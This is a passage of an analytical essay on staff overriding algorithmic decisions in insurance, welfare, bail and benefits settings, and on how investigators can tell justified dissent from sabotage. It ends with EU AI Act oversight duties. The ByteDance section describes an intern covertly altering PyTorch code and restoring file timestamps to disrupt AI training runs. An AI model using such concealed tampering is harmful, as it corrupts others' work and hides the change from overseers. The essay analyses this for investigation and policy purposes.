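Lynch also said a supervisor told her that too many of her patients were appealing. Appeals usually added several days to a stay. If managers count appeals against the employee who delivers the bad news, she has a reason to talk patients out of appealing, even if nobody asks her to. The company said it asked about patients' reasons in order to improve its services.

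UnitedHealth says that physicians make every denial using Medicare's criteria, that the tool is only a guide, and that the company never judges staff on one measure. Physicians may well have signed every denial, but the pressure on a case manager comes earlier, when she decides whether to ask for more days. In at least one case, a physician also considered the prediction. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so UnitedHealth can't have been the only cause of the reliance on predicted dates.

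### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families are suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, and want to represent everyone in the same position. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a summary in HEALTH CARE un-covered by a critic of the insurers, traces the case from its filing in November 2023.

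HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90 percent error rate often quoted in posts about the lawsuit comes from the complaint, which says that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 denials, so we wouldn't know how many were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90 percent. It could also be high, since a patient may be too ill to appeal.

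The judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. The remaining claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not decide whether the algorithm made these decisions, but it required the companies to hand over records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care.

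Those records go back to November 2017, before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it started using the algorithm. They could show whether the company's treatment of staff changed, which interviews with a few former employees can't establish. The court also ordered the companies to produce documents from UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, but not the algorithm's source code. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the algorithm. Because UnitedHealth started using both together, the increase doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

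In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the Minnesota court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and said it expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip. In a *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps.

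At the same hearing, the court let the companies add a defence. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies it as the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all the allegations. A spokesperson had earlier said the lawsuit "has no merit", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

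### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple averaging formula, not AI, to look for people who had understated their earnings while on benefits. The government's welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the person couldn't explain the difference, the agency could demand repayment.

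The formula fails for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, which the formula spreads evenly across the year at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefits.

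Front-line staff could see this happening. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission into the scheme that she had raised concerns with managers. In early 2017 she also wrote to Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department responsible. Officials heard her concerns, but the department kept using the formula. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

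Taylor objected openly to the right people, and she was right about the formula, so the organisation can't claim that its staff hid the fault. Her experience gave her colleagues little reason to think that another complaint would work. Tampering with the records wouldn't necessarily have helped, though, because a false entry might have spared one person a debt while leaving the formula in place for everyone else.

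### Pressure without an order

Staff may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this with bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already saw a statistical prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state also began to recommend that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the prediction method stayed the same.

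After the 2011 change, decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50 percent. Judges already had the predictions, so the change should have made no difference if they used the tool only for information. Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it. Judges had treated the two groups differently before 2011, so Albright subtracted the old gap from the new one and again attributed an increase of about 50 percent to the recommendation.

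Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a judge releases a man without money bail and he attacks someone, she can say that she followed the state's advice. If the state had advised against release, she would bear more of the blame. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, whose release rates dropped after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime, may also have feared blame.

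The Kentucky data can't show what the judges were thinking. The recommendation also reflected what the legislature wanted, and a conscientious judge might follow it for that reason. Whatever the judges' reasons, a system called "advisory" can still change decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the same pressure mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They treat a recommendation as a default. In their model, a member of staff wants what her employer wants, but she suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. That loss might come from an audit, a reprimand or her own regret.

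Their model fits the benefits office well. The office counts a wrongful suspension as 3 units of harm and a wrongful payment as 1. Let *d* be the extra personal cost to a caseworker of overriding a flag on a claim that proves to be false. She will pay the claim only if the probability of fraud is no higher than:

3 ÷ (3 + 1 + *d*)

If she would lose nothing personally by overriding the AI, this gives the office's own figure of 0.75. The more she would lose, the stronger the evidence she needs before she will override a score of 0.90.

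| Personal cost of a mistaken override (*d*) | Highest probability of fraud at which she will pay | How many times as likely the evidence must be if the claimant is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 18 |

In the earlier payslip example, the probability of fraud fell to 0.60, so the office would want her to pay. But the office has made her afraid of a mistake, and she faces a personal loss of 2 if paying turns out to be wrong, so she suspends the claim instead. If she does this with all fifteen payslip claims, the harm doubles from 9 units to 18.

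Because this penalty applies only when she is wrong, she could still override the AI safely if she had conclusive evidence. A penalty for every override, right or wrong, would be worse. If it were more than 3 units, she would suspend even people she knew to be honest. The former naviHealth employees described a target that worked this way, since extra days counted against them even when Medicare's rules justified the stay.

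McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should make a recommendation less often if staff are afraid to depart from it, and should sometimes make none when its prediction is uncertain. Their paper is theoretical and assumes that staff know how much their private information is worth, which most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city evidently didn't.

### What nurses report

The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports nurses' accounts of pressure from software in the call centres where they advise patients for Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. Most of their complaints are about being monitored themselves. They said managers criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and they objected to an AI tool, which Kaiser tested in 2024, that rated their empathy and tone of voice. The tool may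 be intrusive or inaccurate, but it assesses nurses, so a nurse's objection to it doesn't show that she distrusts an AI's assessment of a patient.

Pa Vue, a nurse who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, said she had seen nurses get lower scores for going against software recommendations about patients because of their professional opinion. The article doesn't include how often this happened or whether the nurses had been right. Their union was about to negotiate a new contract, and AI was likely to be an issue. Kaiser said that it doesn't use average call time to assess performance and that people review the results of its call-centre tools, but it declined to answer questions about how it uses AI to evaluate nurses.

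The Markup also cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses by the union National Nurses United. Two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point conflicted with a computer-generated prediction. That includes nurses who had seen this happen only once, and the figure doesn't show who was right or what the nurse did next.

Monitoring can still make overrides less likely. A nurse can accept a recommendation in seconds, but overriding it may mean asking more questions and explaining herself afterwards. If her employer tracks the length of every call, the extra time can count against her even if no manager objects to overrides. Heavy caseloads have the same effect. The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients had recently handled 40, and said nobody could gather all the necessary information that fast.

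### The employer's case for limiting discretion

The best argument for discouraging overrides is that staff often make predictions worse. If a caseworker thinks a payslip is three times as strong as evidence as it really is, a personal cost of 2 in the formula above exactly corrects her mistake, because it triples the strength of evidence she thinks she needs. Pressure to follow the AI can therefore improve an overconfident caseworker's decisions, even though it would make a perfectly calibrated caseworker's decisions worse.

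An employer also has reason to want consistency. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright found that, as a result, the recommendation widened the racial gap in bail decisions among people with the same score. If every judge had followed it, this gap would not have existed among the defendants it covered.

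UnitedHealth could add that doctors and nursing homes have their own incentives. Ross and Herman acknowledge that nursing homes spent decades keeping patients for as long as possible and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would rather recover at home, and one former care coordinator supported the algorithm because shorter stays reduce the risk of infection. A case manager who grants every request for more time therefore isn't necessarily protecting patients.

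These arguments depend on the system making better decisions than the staff. Researchers had tested the mid-Atlantic bail score against judges. NaviHealth had published no study of how well its algorithm performed in practice and couldn't point reporters to a peer-reviewed test of its discharge dates. In a 2022 paper, a UnitedHealth executive and his co-authors reported that naviHealth saved more than 20 percent per episode of care, but savings don't show whether patients recovered.

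The algorithm also predicts when a patient will leave, whereas Medicare needs to know when she is well enough to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that length of stay depends partly on a patient's family support, home and ability to pay. If many earlier patients left early because their money ran out, an accurate algorithm will predict that the next patient will leave early too, even if she isn't well enough to go. A company that pressed staff to match such predictions would have no reason to expect better medical decisions, even if its staff were overconfident.

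An employer with a well-tested system can limit discretion more carefully than naviHealth did. It can require stronger evidence or a second opinion for an override, without penalising employees who meet that standard. Punishing employees for their total number of overrides discourages careful overrides as well as careless ones.

### Does punishment drive dissent into hiding?

Suppose the benefits office starts to reprimand caseworkers for overrides. A caseworker who thinks a flagged claimant is honest can override the flag and take the reprimand, suspend the claim as the office wants, or secretly lower the income figure so that the flag disappears. The reprimand makes the last two options more attractive. But changing the figure could end her career, while suspending the claim carries no risk for her, so she will most likely suspend it.

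The naviHealth accounts mostly fit this prediction. Staff first complained internally. Later, according to the former case managers, even asking for an extension took some daring. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger. Another case manager privately told a patient's daughter that she had to stay in her lane "or else". Some employees went to the press, and the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* credits their tips for STAT's final story, about secret rules that kept some patients from getting any rehabilitation. These employees acted covertly, but they exposed the system's faults to outsiders rather than feeding it false information.

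Case managers could also have done that, because they typed in the answers on which the prediction depended, such as how much trouble a patient had eating with a spoon. A slightly worse answer might have given the patient a few more days. None of the former case managers who spoke about the 1 percent target describes doing this. That is only weak evidence that it didn't happen, because anyone who had falsified a medical assessment would have good reason to hide it, even in an anonymous interview.

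Research in other workplaces gives the idea some indirect support. Brayne and Christin found that police officers and legal professionals obscured data partly because they feared closer supervision. Cohen and colleagues worried that probation officers would enter false answers if they had no open way to override, but they hadn't measured any falsification. In the laboratory, people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust it, but they had no way to tamper with it secretly.

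Other evidence suggests that staff may resist covertly even when they aren't punished for resisting openly. Christin found people gaming risk scores in courts where judges could generally disregard the scores, and the account managers at the telecommunications company pretended to accept a sales model without first refusing openly. Staff may act secretly to avoid an argument or protect their standing. An employer that tolerates overrides will still have some hidden resistance, and the studies don't show how much more it would have if it punished overrides.

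A change in policy would offer a better test. If the benefits office began to reprimand caseworkers and claims then started to cluster just below the score that triggers a flag, caseworkers would most likely be adjusting the inputs. Managers couldn't detect this from the override rate alone. A fall from 10 percent to 2 percent could mean that caseworkers had come to trust the model, had given up on honest claimants, or had learned to keep them from being flagged.

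## Can justified dissent be told from sabotage after the fact?

After an override, an investigator can usually establish what a member of staff did and sometimes what she knew, but her reasons are harder to determine. In the benefits office, a caseworker who pays flagged claims because she has good evidence can leave the same log entries as one who pays them to discredit the fraud model. The outcomes of the claims are a poor guide to her motive, and so is any difference between her figures and her colleagues'. It helps more to find out whether she hid anything or changed any data, and what she wrote at the time. Even then, doubts can remain. A former intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance has admitted to interfering with a colleague's work, but two years later the people involved still disagree about how long it went on and why he did it.

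### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose a caseworker makes 30 overrides in a quarter, each justified by a payslip or similar evidence that lowers the probability of fraud to 0.60. About 18 of the 30 claims will still be false, causing 18 units of harm, whereas suspending all 30 would have caused 36. An auditor who counts errors will find her wrong 60 percent of the time and may think her careless or malicious, even though she halved the harm.

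Counting units of harm instead would be fairer, but luck matters a lot in a single quarter. Her overrides do less harm than suspensions as long as no more than 22 of the 30 claims are false. About 4 percent of the time, 23 or more will be false, and her good decisions will look harmful to the auditor.

Suppose a colleague wants the model to look useless, so he pays 30 claims that he knows each have a 0.80 probability of fraud. These are bad overrides, but in about 24 percent of quarters at most 22 of the claims will be false, and he will appear from his record to have spared the office some harm.

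Results become more informative over a longer period, provided the office ever learns which paid claims were false. If 28 of the first caseworker's 30 claims had been false, the auditor could be fairly sure that she was overrating her evidence, which would be a good reason to retrain her. But an honest caseworker who keeps falling for forged payslips will have the same results as a dishonest one who knows they are forged.

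Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, although 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The man survived in one version and died in another. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the result gave them no reason to change their opinion of the choice. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The students who were asked about it felt that they shouldn't take the result into account, but they did anyway.

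The first of these five experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias. Each participant in the original judged both versions of a case, while in the repetition each saw only one. The second design is closer to the auditor's position, because she sees only what happened.

Knowing the result also changes which facts seem important. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff gave people accounts of events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people thought the ending they were given had been more likely all along, even when it was false, and they changed their minds about which details had mattered. They were mostly unaware of this and overestimated what they would have known without being told. Similarly, an auditor who knows that a payslip was forged may notice its odd typeface,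 feel sure that the caseworker noticed it too, and conclude that she let the claim through on purpose.

Probation officers also override risk scores. In *Trust the process not the product* (2019), the Colorado Division of Probation Services recommends that their supervisors consider what an officer knew when making a decision before giving feedback on it. It also suggests asking officers how they would handle a different situation, to check whether they are relying on a rule only because it worked before.

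### Disagreeing with an AI that was right

People may judge a mistake more severely if an AI system got the answer right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 participants hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality that AI had detected. They were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too.

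The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the participants weren't simply reacting to a bad result. They may have reasoned that a doctor who has been warned should look more carefully. That is sensible if the warnings are usually right. But suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show bleeding. A radiologist who examines them all carefully will dismiss about 95 flags, so dismissing one doesn't suggest that she was careless.

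Participants judged radiologists less harshly when they knew how often the AI made mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Real jurors would benefit from the same information. Nobody sues a radiologist for correctly dismissing a false alarm, so jurors see the one flag she should have acted on but not the 95 she was right to reject.

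Bernstein's team later used nearly 300 mock jurors to compare two ways for a radiologist to work with AI. In one, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal, and the radiologist then reviewed it and judged it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both cases, the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist who had read the scan twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

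This suggests that people give credit for a careful process, even when it fails. The cases were hypothetical, though, and AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up study can't predict the outcomes of real ones. The jurors were also deciding who was liable for a mistake. Nobody had accused the radiologist of wanting the AI to fail, and a jury would need different evidence to decide whether that was true.

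### Searching for saboteurs in the figures

The office could look for caseworkers with unusual patterns of decisions instead of judging each decision separately. Suppose 2 of its 200 caseworkers are saboteurs, and a statistical test flags 90 percent of saboteurs and 5 percent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.8 saboteurs and 9.9 innocent caseworkers, so only about 15 percent of the people it flags will be saboteurs. A manager who knows that the test catches 90 percent of saboteurs may wrongly assume that anyone it flags is 90 percent likely to be one.

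In odds, as in the payslip example, a flag raises the chance of sabotage from 1:99 to about 2:11. The test is therefore useful for choosing whose files to read first, but a flag alone doesn't justify punishing anyone, because about five in six of the people flagged would be innocent.

Some caseworkers will stand out purely by chance. If all 200 had the same 10 percent chance of overriding any given flag, about eight would still override 16 or more of 100 flags in one month. The office can reduce this problem by testing people again. If the second test were independent of the first and just as accurate, about 77 percent of those who failed both would be saboteurs.

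But an innocent caseworker may stand out for a lasting reason. If the model scores people in shared housing too high, someone who handles most of those claims will have an unusually high override rate every month. So will someone who often receives documents after the model has run, or someone who thinks a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment. Repeating the test will flag the same people without making it any more likely that they are saboteurs.

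The office would also struggle to learn what share of saboteurs its test catches, because it can check the test only against those already caught. A test that works on them may miss more careful saboteurs. For example, a test that looks for frequent overrides will miss a caseworker who lowers income figures to prevent flags.

### Evidence of intent

Once a caseworker is under suspicion, an investigator needs evidence about her in particular. For each piece of evidence, he should ask how much more common it is among saboteurs than among innocent people. If it is just as common among frightened or busy employees, it adds nothing to the case against her. The table covers six kinds of evidence that might suggest sabotage.

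| Evidence | How an innocent person could show it | How a saboteur could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons written at the time are missing, vague or false | She was in a hurry and chose the first item in the menu | He writes a specific, plausible reason for every override |
| Concealment | She feared a reprimand | He acts openly and hides only his motive |
| Altered inputs or logs | She corrected a genuine error but forgot to save the proof | He leaves the data alone and uses his power to override |
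| Personal gain | An honest override happened to save her some work | He acts out of conviction and gains nothing |
| Different treatment of similar cases | She knew something about one claimant that isn't in the file | He applies the same bad rule to everyone |
| Failure to use the available channels | She had seen managers ignore or punish a colleague's complaint | He files a complaint first, as cover |

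Reasons written at the time are usually more reliable than later explanations, because the writer didn't yet know how the case would turn out. They are most useful when someone can check them. If a caseworker wrote that an employer had confirmed a claimant's hours by telephone, the investigator can call the employer. If her note turned out to be false, that would be strong evidence against her. A missing explanation is much weaker evidence, particularly if her colleagues rarely write one either.

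Altered data is often the best evidence of sabotage because an authorised override doesn't require changing any data. But investigators have to consider how honest corrections arise. If a caseworker's corrections nearly always lower claimants' recorded income, that may be because claimants complain only about figures that are too high. It would be more suspicious if her corrected scores clustered just below the threshold for a flag.

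Evidence that a person hid something may not show why. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal account. Prosecutors said he also had an intern use his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, but in August 2026 the judge overturned the espionage conviction and let the theft convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding was not accused of sabotage, but his case shows that a court can establish what someone did without establishing whom he meant to help.

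Sometimes the best evidence about motive comes from outside the employer's systems. In September 2024, an engineer named Wang at a Beijing technology company ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data and halted its AI projects. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), he claimed he had thought the data was useless. The claim had some basis, because the company had told his own department to move its files off those servers. But the company had told staff they would lose permission to use the old servers, and he had acknowledged the message.

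Prosecutors then found that Wang had agreed to let an outsider use the company's computing power, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for the outsider's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. If the prosecutors were right, he acted for personal gain and didn't particularly want the other department's projects to fail. No one could have inferred his motive from the deletion command alone, because a careless employee might have typed the same command.

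Personal gain is weak evidence when honest employees benefit in the same way. Every caseworker who overrides a flag avoids the paperwork for a suspension, so the time saved doesn't distinguish a lazy override from a careful one. A caseworker's habit of overriding flags mostly on Friday afternoons would be more telling, but even then, laziness would be a more likely explanation than a wish to make the system fail.

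Comparing similar cases can help test a caseworker's explanation for her overrides. If she says that the model treats people in shared housing unfairly, she should have overridden the flags on them whenever the evidence was similar. If she did so only for people she knew, she was probably doing favours for friends. But consistency doesn't prove good faith, since a caseworker who accepts every flag to get the system shut down is also consistent.

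If an employee complained before she acted, that is good evidence that she already held the belief she cites and didn't invent it after being caught. It doesn't prove that she acted because of it. The lack of a complaint is harder to interpret, because staff may have stayed silent after seeing earlier warnings fail, as Colleen Taylor's did over Robodebt.

An investigator must also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the statistical test puts the odds that a caseworker is a saboteur at 2 to 11, and the investigator finds that she wrote vague reasons, hid a decision from her supervisor and never complained. If each fact were twice as common among saboteurs as among other staff, and independent of the others, the probability that she is a saboteur would rise from 15 percent to 59 percent. But all three may come from her fear of a manager who reprimands people for overrides.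 If they count as one piece of evidence, the probability rises only to 27 percent.

### Sabotage that looks like caution

During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, wrote the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944) for ordinary people who wanted to hinder the enemy from inside. Some of its methods involve damaging equipment, but others would be hard to distinguish from normal office life. The manual advises people to insist on going through "channels", refer matters to committees of at least five, haggle over the wording of minutes and reopen decisions made at the last meeting. It tells supervisors to demand written orders and ask endless questions about them. It also recommends urging caution and questioning whether a group has the authority to make a decision.

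A conscientious caseworker might ask in writing who set the fraud threshold, question whether the office may suspend payments without a hearing, and want to discuss the answer again the following month. An employer that treated this as evidence of sabotage would discourage some of the most useful objections it receives.

Managers can also use caution to undermine a policy. The manual suggests requiring three people to approve something when one would do. A manager who wanted to stop overrides without forbidding them could require three signatures for each. Another might introduce the same rule because he had read that most bail judges make worse decisions when they override a risk score. Nobody could tell from the rule alone which manager had written it.

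Investigators can learn something from how a person responds once their question is answered or the problem is fixed. If the engineers show the caseworker that the shared-housing scores are accurate, and she raises a new objection every time they answer the previous one, she may be trying to delay the system, or she may have found the answers unconvincing. An investigator can check whether the new objections are specific enough to test, and whether she ever accepts that she was wrong.

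In a country under enemy occupation, a fair number of slow and fussy clerks might be resisting on purpose, but in an ordinary benefits office almost none are. The OSS manual was a set of instructions, so it doesn't show how many people followed them or whether they worked. It does show that a saboteur can choose behaviour that always has an innocent explanation.

### The ByteDance intern

Technical evidence can sometimes identify a saboteur, as it did at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The case involved interference with AI training experiments, not anyone overriding an AI assessment. Tian Keyu, a student who had interned there since 2021, lost his position in August 2024. In a notice to staff that November, ByteDance alleged that he had been unhappy with how his team allocated resources and that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training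 runs.

In 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, people at ByteDance said that Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern. The company sued him for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars), plus expenses and a public apology. The alleged damage had already grown as the story spread. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave a headline figure of 10 million dollars, but ByteDance disputed the large loss figures.

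A Beijing court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, or about 75,000 dollars. It rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian has said he considers the award fair.

In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted to interfering with another intern's programs but denied wanting the computing power for himself. He said the other intern had been taking people's resources and stopping their work, and that the team leader had done nothing after members complained. Tian said he used an AI model to write a program that stopped or froze the intern's tasks, and ran the program about five times in roughly ten days. He called this "simple justice" but accepted that it was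 wrong. He also conceded that the other intern had administrator rights and had behaved more openly than he had, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026).

Tian's own account makes him a saboteur in the sense used here, though perhaps a sincere one. He acted secretly and meant the other intern's programs to fail. If his colleagues really had complained without result, his motive is easier to believe. But he could have taken examples of the stopped programs to someone above the team leader. His tampering gave the managers no new information about the other intern's behaviour.

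Several former colleagues give a very different account in a document that three of them have endorsed under their own names. They say the interference affected two projects over about four months and that researchers lost a great deal of time to it. On 30 July 2024, the team found altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a widely used program for building AI models. Login records reportedly showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, the team found code in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training.

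The colleagues also allege that scripts replaced PyTorch files and then restored their modification times and permissions, making the failures look random. They say Tian took part in meetings to find the cause. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) cautions that these are one side's allegations and that a firm conclusion would require the original evidence.

If the login records and the code are genuine, they are strong evidence of who changed that machine. They are weaker evidence that the same person caused failures on other machines months earlier, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. An independent examiner could compare the dates of those failures with the login records and test whether the scripts reproduce the failures. The length of the campaign also matters, because five interruptions in ten days would fit a quarrel with one person better than four months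 of damage to two projects.

Restored modification times would be especially hard to explain innocently. Many programs preserve a file's date when they copy it, but a script that changes a file and then restores the old date is probably meant to hide the change. Such a script would also contradict Tian's description of stopping a few tasks by hand. It wouldn't show whether he wanted to protect his colleagues, punish a rival or get more computing power, because he would have had reason to hide the change in each case.

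An investigator in the benefits office would rarely have evidence this good. ByteDance's team could look for code that nobody was supposed to alter, but a caseworker is allowed to override the AI. Her log entry shows only that she did so, and the investigator must still find out whether she did it honestly.

### When an employer starts with the complainer

ByteDance's researchers started with damaged code and worked back to a person. An employer that starts with a person who has complained, and then searches for wrongdoing, is more likely to mistake dissent for sabotage. Someone preparing a complaint may behave like an insider threat. A caseworker who wants to prove that the model treats shared housing unfairly might open files outside her own caseload, copy figures and contact someone outside the office, and software that detects data theft would probably flag her.

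In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, suspected several of its own scientists of leaking companies' confidential information. The scientists had objected to the approval of devices they thought unsafe or ineffective. The agency put software on their work computers that recorded their screens and keystrokes. The FDA had a duty to protect trade secrets, but its monitoring went well beyond finding out who had leaked a particular document and collected legally protected communications, including messages to lawyers and members of Congress. Congressional investigators criticised the agency for this in a 2014 report, *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA*.

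Formal insider-threat programmes have had similar difficulties. In 2011, President Obama ordered US agencies that handle classified information to set up such programmes, but barred them from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. Three years later, Senator Charles Grassley said the FBI had told congressional staff that whistleblowers would have to register to be protected, so that the staff running its programme would know to avoid them. Employees who feared retaliation would have good reason not to register, and a saboteur could register to avoid scrutiny.

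The consequences can be serious, as the prosecution of Thomas Drake shows. Drake, a National Security Agency employee, had raised concerns internally and had also given a newspaper reporter information that he said was unclassified. In 2010, the Justice Department treated him as a danger to national security and charged him with ten felonies, including offences under the Espionage Act. It dropped all ten the following year, shortly before the trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for exceeding his authorised use of a computer.

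An investigator is less likely to confuse justified dissent with sabotage if they ask what the employee did to the AI system. A caseworker who sends the system's error rates to a regulator may have broken confidentiality rules, but unlike one who alters files, she has left intact the evidence investigators can use to test her complaint.

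## What does the law require?

From December 2027, organisations in the European Union that use AI to help decide on jobs, loans or public benefits will have to give someone the power to override it. EU banks that use their own credit models must already record every override of a rating and check how the borrower fared. The law can protect staff who report a fault, even if they turn out to be mistaken, but it generally doesn't protect those who secretly tamper with a system. A sincere motive is no defence to a charge of damaging the system.

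### Who must be able to override?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to build these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to stop the system and, in any particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Suppliers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer produces.

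Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. If the benefits office let caseworkers comment on a flag but never pay a flagged claim, they would not have the authority to oversee the system. But the Act doesn't require the office to give that authority to all 200 caseworkers. A few supervisors might be enough, if they had time to look at the claims.

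The Act also has no rule against counting overrides in a performance review. A lawyer could reasonably argue that an employer who punishes every override has taken away the authority and support that Article 26 requires, but the courts have yet to test this reading. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

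Some of the most damaging systems would fall outside the Act, which covers software that infers how to produce its results but not software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A fraud model fitted to old claims would probably count as AI, but Robodebt's averaging formula probably wouldn't, even though it produced false debts on a large scale and staff had good reason to want to override it.

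These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation known as the Omnibus. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The December 2027 date also covers credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

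The benefits office may have even longer to comply. A system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, that exemption ends in August 2030 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). An office that installed its fraud model in 2025 and made no significant design changes could therefore spend five years using it to suspend claims before Article 14 applied.

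In the meantime, an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have serious effects on a person. Organisations used to assume that they could avoid this rule by having a person sign off at the end. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. An employer that presses staff to accept nearly every score may therefore lose the argument that a person made the decision.

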